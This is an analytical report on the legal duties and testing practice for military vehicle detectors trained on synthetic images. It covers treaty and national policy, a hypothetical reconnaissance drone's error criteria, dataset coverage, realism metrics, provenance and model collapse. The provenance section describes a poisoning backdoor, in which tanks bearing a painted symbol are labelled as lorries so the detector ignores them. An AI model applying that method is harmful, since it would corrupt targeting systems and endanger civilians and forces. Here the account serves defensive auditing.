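Neither Article 36 nor the rules on distinction and precautions mention training data. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for the training data of high-risk civilian systems, but it excludes systems made exclusively for military use. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, data sources should be auditable, but the principles do not specify what an auditor should accept.

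A newer US instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, comes close. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI in software development must keep a record of models, versions and "significant datasets used to generate or test software". The instruction mainly concerns programmers who use AI tools to write and check code, and it is not a weapons rule, but a project office could demand the same record for a detector's training images.

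None of these rules sets a maximum share of synthetic data or a minimum share of real data. A state may train a detector only on rendered images, provided its forces can use the finished system lawfully. This seems sensible, because a quota would be a poor guide to performance. A few hundred well-chosen photographs can help more than thousands of near-identical ones. But it also means that nearly all the evidence that forces can use the system lawfully has to come from tests.

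### Testing duties in the United States

US policy is more specific about testing than the treaty. The current published version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from January 2023. Its best-known requirement, quoted in Military Times, is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

To support that judgment, the directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The tests must show that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences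 small. Later changes to the system require more testing, and some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

The requirement to test against an adapting adversary is particularly hard to meet with synthetic data, because an enemy who learns how the detector works will look for camouflage and decoys that nobody thought to render. A project needs people whose job is to fool the system, preferably by putting real camouflage nets and decoys in front of a real camera.

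The directive sets no error rate and no number of trials. A separate Pentagon manual, DoDM 5000.101 (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, typical users try the equipment in realistic conditions, whereas developmental testing mostly lets engineers check it against the design. Under US law, an assessment of a major weapons programme based entirely on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing. This helps guard against relying on synthetic test scores alone, but the rule may not cover a cheap reconnaissance drone, which may never become a major programme.

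The 2023 directive may change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst complained that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had anticipated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reports. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected policy to change more often.

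President Trump ordered the update to the directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue the update and called for annual reviews afterward. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it. Anyone who cites the directive in a test plan should check which version is in force.

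Observers disagree about how much the update will change. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says it could radically alter the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. On testing, the evidence so far better supports Horowitz. According to Mondaq, the memorandum demands AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires tests for security and reliability. It is harder to predict how the human role will change, although AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for systems that respect the chain of command.

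### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's main internal directive on the subject is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It covers the whole life of an AI system, including its data and models, and makes senior officers answerable for responsible use. A British team working with synthetic images should therefore expect to explain where the images came from as well as report how the detector performed.

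Callahan lists NATO's six principles of responsible use as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle covers testing for explicit, well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Traceability and bias mitigation are especially relevant to synthetic data. For instance, if every tractor in the rendered scenes is green, the detector may do badly with yellow ones, and the team can find the cause only if it knows how the scenes were made.

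The principles are political commitments that member states carry out through their own procedures. They contain no thresholds, so two allies could endorse them and still disagree about whether the same test result is acceptable.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

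Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people.

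In an earlier dispute that bore directly on testing, the American and Russian delegations got several provisions removed from the draft on the last day of talks in September, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, which cites the Washington Post. These included requirements that AI systems behave "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The account comes from unnamed participants in closed meetings, so it calls for some caution.

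If the two words had stayed in, testers would have had an international text to cite, though it would still have given no figures. Dropping them from a draft does not remove any of states' existing duties. Until the experts finish, testers work from the existing law of armed conflict and their own country's policy.

### Model practices and the dispute over special rules

The most direct international guidance on test data is in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which describes 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on over nearly two years. The experts could not bind their governments because they met in a "track 2" dialogue, a format for academics and former officials instead of serving negotiators.

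The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), first says that test data must come from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, "ideally based on real-world data". But it adds that real data may be scarce and that synthetic data may have to supplement it. CNAS's summary leaves out this qualification, so people who read only the summary may think the experts were stricter than they were. The text also calls for measures to assure the custody, provenance and quality of training and test data.

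"Supplement" is a well-chosen word because it implies that some real data is present. "Ideally" is weaker, because a government with no real test images could claim that it had done what circumstances allowed.

Other practices narrow that loophole. Plans should specify how much testing will take place in simulation and how testers will validate it, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the system. Testing should include real-world conditions and be repeated before the system moves to a different operational environment. The results should also let a lawyer judge whether the system complies with international law. Until states have more experience, the experts recommend caution where the effects of a new system are unknown or disputed.

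The practices treat synthetic data as one item in a general testing regime. A UNIDIR seminar in October 2024 discussed whether synthetic data needs its own rules, and Mantellassi's report found no consensus. At that time, no legislation dealt specifically with synthetic data and there was no international standard for generating it, although standards bodies had begun work.

Supporters of new rules fear that if data frameworks barely cover synthetic data, it could escape scrutiny while causing the same harm as bad real data. Synthetic data also puts more people, sometimes outside contractors, between the original recordings and the finished system, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible for an error. Smaller states may depend on private companies both to produce the data and to evaluate it.

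Sceptics reply that bias, unreliability and poor traceability are familiar problems with real data too, so states should first extend their existing practices. They also think rigid guidelines would be premature while there is no agreed best practice. Even closeness to reality, the obvious measure of quality, can be wrong for some purposes, because military planners sometimes want scenarios that have never happened.

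A test set of real images held out from training measures a detector's performance whether the detector was trained on images from a camera, a game engine or an image generator such as FLUX. But to confirm that the test images were held out, the evaluator needs a record of how the synthetic data was made, including any photographs used to adapt an image generator. The project's contract can require that record without a new law.

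### From duties to criteria: a reconnaissance drone

A hypothetical unarmed reconnaissance drone flies over roads and towns. A detector trained mostly on rendered images examines every vehicle and marks those it classifies as armoured military vehicles. An operator looks at each marked vehicle and decides whether to report it.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms such as this drone, and it is debatable whether software that only informs an attack is a "means of warfare" under Article 36. A careful state would review the drone anyway, because if artillery fires at whatever the operator reports, a false mark can lead to deaths just as an error in a missile's guidance can.

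The project allows the detector to miss at most 10 per cent of armoured vehicles and falsely mark at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. The first limit is mostly a military requirement, since a drone that misses half the tanks is of little use. The second makes the principle of distinction measurable. Neither figure comes from any law, so the project has to justify both by how the marks are used afterwards.

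Both limits apply by day and by night, in open and in built-up terrain. With $m_c$ for the share of armoured vehicles missed in condition $c$, and $f_c$ for the share of civilian vehicles falsely marked, the testers have to show for all four combinations that:

$$m_c\le 0.10,\qquad f_c\le 0.01$$

That makes eight separate claims. An average would be easier to pass, but it could hide a failure in one condition. Suppose the false-mark rate is 0.5 per cent in three of the conditions and 2.5 per cent in towns at night. With equal numbers of vehicles in each, the average is 1 per cent, even though the drone performs badly in towns at night, where a mistake is likely to endanger the most people.

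The testers must show each claim at 95 per cent confidence, which means using a procedure that would pass a detector whose true rate is over the limit no more than 5 times in 100. An observed rate of exactly 1 per cent isn't enough, because a somewhat worse detector could achieve it by luck. How far below the limit the result must fall depends on the number of vehicles in the test.

The criteria must also define what counts as one error. A drone may film the same car in 30 frames. If each frame carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a false mark, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26 per cent. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a limit per frame is still not the same as a limit per vehicle. This project counts errors per vehicle because the operator deals with vehicles.

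Someone must also decide before testing how to score ambiguous cases. An unarmoured army lorry is not what the operator asked for, but marking it is not a false mark in the legal sense, because the lorry is military. A burnt-out tank looks like a target but is no longer a threat. If the testers decide how to score such cases after seeing the results, they will be tempted to favour the detector.

A detector can also meet the overall limit while performing badly on one type of vehicle. Suppose 100 of 9,950 civilian vehicles are tractors and the detector marks half of them. Those 50 false marks are about half of the permitted total, so the drone might still pass despite being useless around farms. The project should report the false-mark rate separately for tractors, buses and ambulances, and a reviewer could reasonably refuse approval because of a high rate in one group.

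Error rates cover only some of the duties. The table sets out how the others could become criteria for the same drone.

| Duty | Criterion for the drone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | False marks on at most 1% of civilian vehicles in each condition | Held-out real test set that includes buses, tractors and ambulances |
| Precautions in attack | The operator can inspect and reject every mark, and rejects most false ones | Trials with ordinary operators at a realistic pace |
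| Function against an adapting enemy (Directive 3000.09) | Both limits still hold with nets, decoys and improvised armour | Staged trials with a team that tries to fool the detector |
| Reliability in a defined use (NATO) | The drone warns the operator when it leaves its approved conditions | Flights across the edge of those conditions |
| Provenance of data (model practices) | Every image has a recorded source, and no test footage fed the generator | Audit of the datasets |

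### Why most of the marks can still be wrong

Whether a false-mark rate of 1 per cent is strict enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the drone encounters for every armoured one.

Suppose the drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are armoured. At the permitted limits, it finds 45 of the 50 and falsely marks 1 per cent of the 9,950 civilian vehicles, which is about 100. The operator therefore receives about 145 marks, of which 45 (31 per cent) are correct. The rest, more than two in three, are on civilian vehicles.

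The general formula for the share of correct marks, with $p$ as the proportion of armoured vehicles, is:

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

The two error rates stay fixed in the next table, and only the traffic changes.

| Armoured vehicles among 10,000 | Correct marks | False marks | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
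| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The last row shows how a test can mislead even when every image is real. Testers like to use equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles because that measures both error rates efficiently. On such a set, 99 per cent of the marks are right. The two error rates carry over to the field if the vehicles and conditions are similar, but the share of correct marks falls in ordinary traffic, where a higher proportion of vehicles are civilian. A commander who expects 99 per cent there will trust the drone's marks too much.

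A project team can also start from the result it wants. If the operator needs 90 per cent of marks to be right in an area with 50 armoured vehicles among 10,000, the detector can make at most 5 false marks. That is 0.05 per cent of the civilian vehicles, a limit 20 times stricter than the original one. If all but 5 of the armoured vehicles leave, the original detector produces about 20 false marks for every correct one, even though its software hasn't changed.

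The operator may filter out many of the false marks. If the operator rejects nine in ten of them and keeps every correct mark, 45 correct marks and 10 false ones remain, so 82 per cent of the reports are right. But the rejection rate is an assumption until somebody measures it. A tired operator may start to dismiss marks without looking if there are two false alarms for every tank, or to approve them without looking if most are correct. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* cites a Pentagon proposal that makes testing the human and machine together a separate category, alongside tests of the algorithm, the integrated system and operations with real users. The drone needs that test, using realistic traffic rather than a set stocked with tanks.

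### Whether an error rate can stand for a legal judgement

Meeting all eight limits shows that a detector can usually tell armoured vehicles from civilian ones. It does not show that a particular object is a lawful target at a particular moment, which is what the law requires. For example, an army may use an armoured vehicle as an ambulance and paint a red cross on it. If the drone marked that vehicle, the test could score the mark as correct even though the vehicle is protected from attack. A civilian pickup truck can become a lawful target when fighters load it with rockets, but the test would count a mark on it as an error.

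Proportionality is even further from what the detector measures, because it depends on who is near the vehicle and how much its destruction would matter. Callahan accepts that it can't be judged from an accuracy score. For systems that recommend strikes, he proposes simulated problems in which evaluators check whether the AI suggests less harmful alternatives, such as a smaller munition, and advises against attacks that would cause excessive harm. These tests could expose a bad system, but the evaluators must first decide which harm is excessive, so the correct answers still depend on their legal judgement.

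Any permitted percentage of false marks also faces a moral objection, because civilians are protected as individuals. The driver of a wrongly marked bus gains nothing from the 99 buses that the detector ignored. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* discusses Roff and Danks's distinction between trusting a machine to be predictable and trusting it to act in line with ethical values. People trust one another in the second way because they know what the other person believes and cares about. It is hard to see how a false-mark rate could provide a basis for that kind of trust.

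The case for numerical criteria starts from the wording of the law, which requires feasible precautions. No precautions can exclude all error, and soldiers misidentify vehicles too, particularly at night and under fire. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* itself argues that tests should compare a weapon with the available alternatives, including a human. If the drone makes fewer mistakes than the observers it replaces, rejecting it because it has a measured error rate could leave civilians worse off. The comparison requires testing the observers in the same light, over the same terrain and with the same time to decide.

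A claim of reliability is almost impossible to dispute unless it includes numbers. A reviewer cannot check whether a system "performs well in urban areas", but can test whether it "misidentifies at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in built-up terrain at night, at 95 per cent confidence".

The two sides are closer than they sound. A high error rate can disqualify a system. For example, if a detector mistakes a third of all buses for targets, no commander can rely on it to distinguish targets in a town. But a low error rate establishes only one of the facts needed for a lawful decision. The reviewer must still judge whether the remaining checks are realistic, and the commander must judge the attack.

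Those judgements become harder as the human role shrinks. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. For the hypothetical drone, about 100 false marks among 10,000 vehicles are tolerable if an operator has time to reject most of them. If its software started an attack on each mark, the same 1 per cent would mean about 100 attacks on civilian vehicles, minus any that the person monitoring it stopped.

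## Checking the synthetic dataset before training

The error limits for the hypothetical reconnaissance drone apply to the finished detector, but examining its training images can reveal some of the reasons it might exceed them. If no scene shows fog at night, or no ambulance appears anywhere, the team can find the gap before training and quickly render the missing scenes. After training, the same gap shows up only as a poor score whose cause the team has to find, and it may not show up at all if the test images have the same gap.

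### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the operating conditions that a dataset contains. To measure it, the team lists the factors that vary in the field and divides each into a few values. A list for the drone might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Terrain | desert, farmland, forest, town |
| Light | midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Flying height | 50, 100, 200, 400 metres |
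| Concealment | none, net, foliage, partly behind a wall |

One value from each row makes a full combination, such as a vehicle under a net in a foggy town at dusk, seen from 100 metres. There are $4^5=1{,}024$ of these. A renderer could produce them all, but ten such factors would give more than a million, so testers usually count smaller combinations. Pairwise coverage is the share of all possible pairs of values, taken from two different factors, that occur together in at least one image. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values:

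$$\binom{5}{2}\times 4^2=160$$

Every scene contains ten of these pairs, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 scenes, and a carefully chosen set of 16 is enough.

Pairs are a sensible place to start because interactions among a few components cause nearly all software failures, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck. White paint is a problem only against certain backgrounds, so a dataset with many white trucks and many backgrounds could still lack white trucks against those backgrounds.

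The list of missing pairs is more useful than the coverage percentage, because even a few missing pairs can rule out many full combinations. Suppose the drone's dataset contains every pair except fog at night and nets in towns. Its pairwise coverage is 158 out of 160, or almost 99 per cent. But each missing pair rules out 64 of the 1,024 full combinations, and together they rule out 124, about 12 per cent.

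One image per pair is also far too few for training. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single test containing the right combination often reveals an ordinary software fault, whereas a model learns a combination by seeing it repeatedly. The team should count the images for each pair as well as check that the pair exists, but no count guarantees a good result. In the pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues, an uneven spread of combinations sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

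Coverage can also show whether a dataset suits a new place. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a model that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse in Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did not do worse in the south. The northern set contained more of the pairs found in the southern set than the reverse. Adding a small number of images chosen to supply missing pairs raised accuracy more than adding the same number at random.

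The result depends on choosing factors that affect the model. Lanus and Freeman report that, in a separate test on satellite images of aircraft, landscape type and hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false detections, while maximum viewing angle affected neither. A team can test whether factors affect the model by leaving one combination of factor values out of training, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether performance on that combination falls.

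Civil aviation has the most developed procedure for checking coverage. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to show that test data covers all the conditions in which an AI component is meant to operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for a collision-avoidance system. The first steps are to group related factors and remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, which cut the space to be covered by roughly 60 per cent. The rest is divided into ranges, and every combination that has no data is listed and filled with new simulations. The paper describes coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient to guarantee it.

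A dataset can contain every combination and still have the proportions wrong. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the proportions in the data, $Q$, with those expected in operation, $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

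If half the drone's flights take place at night but only 20 per cent of its images show night scenes, the result is about 0.22. On the researchers' scale, which has no regulatory force, that is a moderate mismatch, and the dataset needs more night images. They rejected using the better-known chi-squared test on large datasets. With millions of samples, such a test can flag differences too small to matter.

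A training set may depart from the expected proportions on purpose, for example to show rare and dangerous scenes more often than they occur. The team should write down the reason so that a reviewer can distinguish a deliberate departure from a mistake.

### How realistic the images are

Fidelity is how closely synthetic images resemble real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network called Inception, trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features, which capture things such as texture and shape. FID compares the mean and spread of these features in the two sets. In the form given in *FLORA* (2025), with $r$ for real and $s$ for synthetic, it is:

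$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_s\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the mean of the features, $\Sigma$ describes how they vary individually and together, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula simplifies to $(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If both sets have a mean of 5 but the real images have a standard deviation of 2 and the synthetic ones 1, the distance is 1 because the synthetic images vary too little. A lower distance is better, but a distance of zero shows only that the means and spreads match.

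FID is less dependable for military data for two reasons. First, it needs many images, and a project with only 30 photographs of an enemy vehicle cannot estimate how FID's 2,048 features vary together. Second, those features come from the Inception network, which was trained on everyday photographs, so they may not suit military images. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric for Augmenting Small Dataset Retinal* (2025) raises this second concern about medical images, and it applies at least as strongly to radar.

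Another test is to train a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones and then try it on images it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, 50 per cent accuracy means the classifier found no usable difference, and 99 per cent means it found an obvious one. The test can reveal differences nobody thought to measure. It can also pick up trivial ones, such as file compression, so the team should first save all the images in the same format and size.

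Neither test measures whether a detector will learn its task from the images. Realistic images may lack variety. The implausible scenes used in domain randomisation would fail both tests but can still improve a detector.

Neither FID nor human ratings of realism reliably predicts how useful a dataset will be for training. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) tested models that label the ground in aerial and satellite images. Models trained on real data alone scored 76.5 out of 100 on average. Adding generated images made the training set's FID much worse, raising it from 2.1 to 21.3, yet the average score rose slightly, to 77.6. People rated one dataset more realistic than another, by 3.42 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but training on it gave a lower score, 58.3 against 66.2.

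In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) added images from six generators to three real datasets and tested the resulting detectors on real images. For potted plants, the best mixture raised the detection score from 0.160 to 0.209, a gain of about 31 per cent. For traffic signs, where the detector was already good, the best gain was 1.5 per cent. When the detector was first trained on a large general set of photographs, the gains almost disappeared. Once the researchers controlled for the number of images added, no single measure of image quality, including FID, consistently predicted which images would help.

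A good FID score can also reflect the wrong kind of similarity. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) compared sets of 10,000 aerial frames with real reference images. A narrow set from the same footage as the reference images scored as closer to them than balanced sets from elsewhere. If all of a defence team's real footage comes from one place, using FID could likewise lead the team to prefer a narrow dataset to a balanced one.

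The scores do have some value. When Nam and colleagues kept the scenes the same and varied only their appearance, FID ranked 20 training sets in nearly the same order as the detectors' results, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical order). Their own measure, which compares only images with similar numbers and sizes of objects, reached 0.98. The researchers work for GenGenAI, a company, and were testing their own method, but the result for FID is plausible, and the retinal study also found some relationship between FID and usefulness.

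FID is therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of the same generator on the same scenes, but a poor choice for a pass mark in a contract. Using image scores to discard individual pictures looks no more reliable. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026), which covers six datasets, found that filtering the generated images did not consistently improve detection.

### Thales's trial-training test

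If image scores cannot show whether a dataset is useful, the team can test it by training a small model on it. The defence company Thales and the AI company Faculty propose this in *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (Thales, 2025). Their task was to distinguish a target from seabed clutter in acoustic images. They had only 28 real examples of the target and made 1,248 synthetic ones with a rendering program and a generative model.

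Measurements showed early on that the synthetic images contained less fine detail and were more uniform than the real ones. Thales does not treat such differences as proof of bad data, but developers can use them to decide how to adjust the synthetic images, for example by adding noise.

The companies then trained the same small model on six mixtures. The table gives two scores from 0 to 1. The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) shows how well the model ranks real targets above real clutter. F2 uses a cut-off to decide what counts as a target, and penalises missed targets more than false alarms. "Multiplied" means the team rotated, flipped and altered real target images to make more of them.

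| Training data | Ranking, real | F2, real | F2, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 11 real targets, 1,251 real clutter images, synthetic | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 11 real targets, 12 real clutter images, synthetic | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Multiplied real targets, real clutter, synthetic | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| The same with half the synthetic images | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
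| Multiplied real targets and real clutter only | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.17 in the top row is the most striking result. Thales attributes the gap between real and synthetic scores to synthetic targets being too easy to separate from synthetic clutter. The companies also examined how a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images represented them, and found that it had also learned to tell the two kinds apart.

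But the model in the top row has the best ranking score on real images. Its cut-off was set on tuning data that contained only synthetic images. A badly placed cut-off probably accounts for much of the fall, and adding a few real images to the tuning data might have corrected it.

A buyer should first check whether adding synthetic images improves the model's score on real ones. In Thales's tests, F2 on real images rose from 0.74 to 0.85 with one mixture and fell to 0.58 with another. A small difference between the real and synthetic scores, which Thales treats as the sign of good data, is not enough. On the ranking score, the model trained only on real images had the smallest difference but also the worst result on real images. Training used 11 of the 28 real targets, leaving at most 17 for tuning and testing, so one or two images could change these figures noticeably.

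The procedure is more valuable than the numbers. The team sets aside real images before generating anything, trains a small model on synthetic, mixed and real data, records the scores, and repeats this whenever the generator changes. In Thales' *Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate*, the question is whether data is good enough for a particular use, set of conditions and class of model. Because the team improves the generator against the real images in this loop, the images gradually become tuning data and can't also serve as the held-out real test set.

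### Labels and bias

A rendering script may follow different labelling rules from the people who label real images. For example, the script's bounding box might include a tank's gun barrel, while the people who labelled the real test images stopped at the hull. The detector would then score lower for drawing boxes as it was trained to. The team should use the same rules for all the data, including how much of a vehicle must be visible before it gets a label.

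Generated images need closer inspection because no script placed the objects. Marian and colleagues used a detector to propose boxes, then corrected them by hand and removed images that contained no target. A team that can't inspect every image should sample each vehicle type separately, or it may miss errors in a rare type.

Adding the label as a factor to the coverage table reveals many biases. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tanks, 900 in the desert and 100 in towns, and 1,000 buses, all in towns. A detector that labelled everything in the desert a tank and everything in a town a bus would be right on 95 per cent of these images without using either vehicle's appearance. The dataset therefore has to show each vehicle in each kind of place.

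The coverage table cannot reveal an object that nobody listed. To find missing objects, the team needs to compare an inventory of every 3D model and prompt with what people in the area of operations drive, wear and build. A library made for European driving simulators may have plenty of hatchbacks but no three-wheeled taxis, water tankers or tractors with folded spray booms. These are the objects most likely to become false marks. An hour spent listing the objects in unlabelled footage of the area would expose many of the gaps, and somebody who has lived there will notice others.

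Clothing needs particular care if the system detects people. If every fighter in the dataset wears a headscarf and every civilian wears jeans, the detector can learn to treat local dress as a sign of hostility. The system could then endanger a farmer carrying a spade, even if its score is excellent. The remedy is to show the same clothes on armed and unarmed people, and to include people carrying tools. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) found that filling gaps in coverage improved a model's performance for minorities. That study was not about military images, but the same reasoning applies.

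### Provenance and tampering

The team also needs to know where each image came from. A useful record includes the generator, its version and settings, the 3D models, photographs or prompts used to make the image, and the supplier of each. It also includes every later change, with the date and the person responsible. If the team discovers that a renderer update drew shadows wrongly, it can find and replace the affected images. EASA also expects developers to be able to trace the origin of their data.

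Records also help against poisoning, which is deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker might add a few hundred images of tanks marked with a small painted symbol and label them "lorry". The detector could learn to ignore any tank with that symbol but behave normally otherwise, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Thales warns that poisoning of open datasets is notoriously hard to detect.

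Making the images in-house removes some opportunities for tampering but creates others. An altered texture in a shared library enters every scene that uses it, and a downloaded image generator may itself have been tampered with. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since it was approved, but it can't detect earlier corruption. With rendered images, unlike real photographs, an independent team can also rerun the script with clean models and the same settings, then compare the results. Small differences between graphics cards are normal, but a symbol on a turret that appears in only one set of images suggests tampering.

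Data from a good simulator still needs checking. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews datasets against the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to the review, the driving simulator CARLA explicitly supports traceability, but supports integrity, completeness and representativeness only partially or implicitly.

### Model collapse

Provenance records should also show whether a generator learned from the output of earlier generators. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a language model on real text, then trained each later model on text from the one before. Each generation lost some information, beginning with rare cases, and the output resembled the original text less and less.

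Synthetic data can lose variety when each round is generated from the previous one. Suppose 100 measurements are drawn from a normal distribution, and each later round draws 100 new ones from a normal distribution with the previous round's mean and variance. If the variance is calculated as the average squared distance from the sample mean, it shrinks by 1 per cent per round on average. After 100 rounds its expected value is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of the original. For a military generator, the cases lost first could be the damaged vehicles and unusual camouflage that are most important for training a detector.

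Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on throwing away the old data. In their simplified mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so ten generations bring ten times the error. If each generation instead trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value. Keeping the old data also limited the error in experiments with text, images and molecules. The *Nature* paper found much milder damage when a tenth of the original data was kept for training.

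The reply is convincing for a project that keeps its real data, which is easy to do. Keeping that data does not make the first generation of synthetic images more accurate, though. The reply is also harder to apply when a team adapts an image generator with photographs downloaded from the internet, because some of those photographs may already be synthetic.

Collapse in this sense does not affect data from a pure physics simulation. A radar simulator doesn't learn from its own output, so its errors stay the same however many images it produces. Collapse can still occur if a generative model retouches the simulator's images and then trains on its own results.

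### Where the standards stand

Mantellassi reported in 2024 that there was no agreed benchmark for the quality of synthetic data, and standards bodies have not yet set one. ISO and IEC are preparing an overview of synthetic data in AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 42103. DIN, the German standards body, lists it under the title *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems* as a draft technical report begun in May 2023. Technical reports provide information but do not set requirements, so even the finished version would not give buyers a pass mark.

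A project by the engineering association IEEE is closer to what testers need. P4143, *Standard for Synthetic Data Fidelity and Utility Verification*, is meant to specify measures and procedures for checking how realistic and useful synthetic data is. IEEE approved the project on 4 June 2026 and has not published the standard. Its planned scope is synthetic data for testing and validation, so it may not cover images used only for training. A separate IEEE white paper (2025) recommends formal standards for privacy too.

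CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) maps the general data quality standards relevant to AI in Europe. These standards provide common terms that a contract can use for properties such as completeness and accuracy. The project team still has to decide how many images each pair of conditions needs, and how much a trial model must improve on real images before the dataset is worth using.

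## Testing the trained model on real data

Thales's trial training uses a small model to check whether a dataset is worth using. The model a team intends to field needs a stricter version of this test, in which the team trains one copy on synthetic data, one on the available real data and one on both, then scores all three on the same held-out real test set.

The synthetic-only score shows roughly what to expect for a vehicle that nobody has photographed. The real-only score is the baseline, because it shows what the project could have achieved without synthetic data. The benefit of the synthetic data is the improvement on that baseline:

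$$\Delta=S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{real}}$$

A model trained only on synthetic images can score badly even when $\Delta$ is large, so a poor score is no reason to discard the images. A respectable score doesn't justify using them if $\Delta$ is zero or negative.

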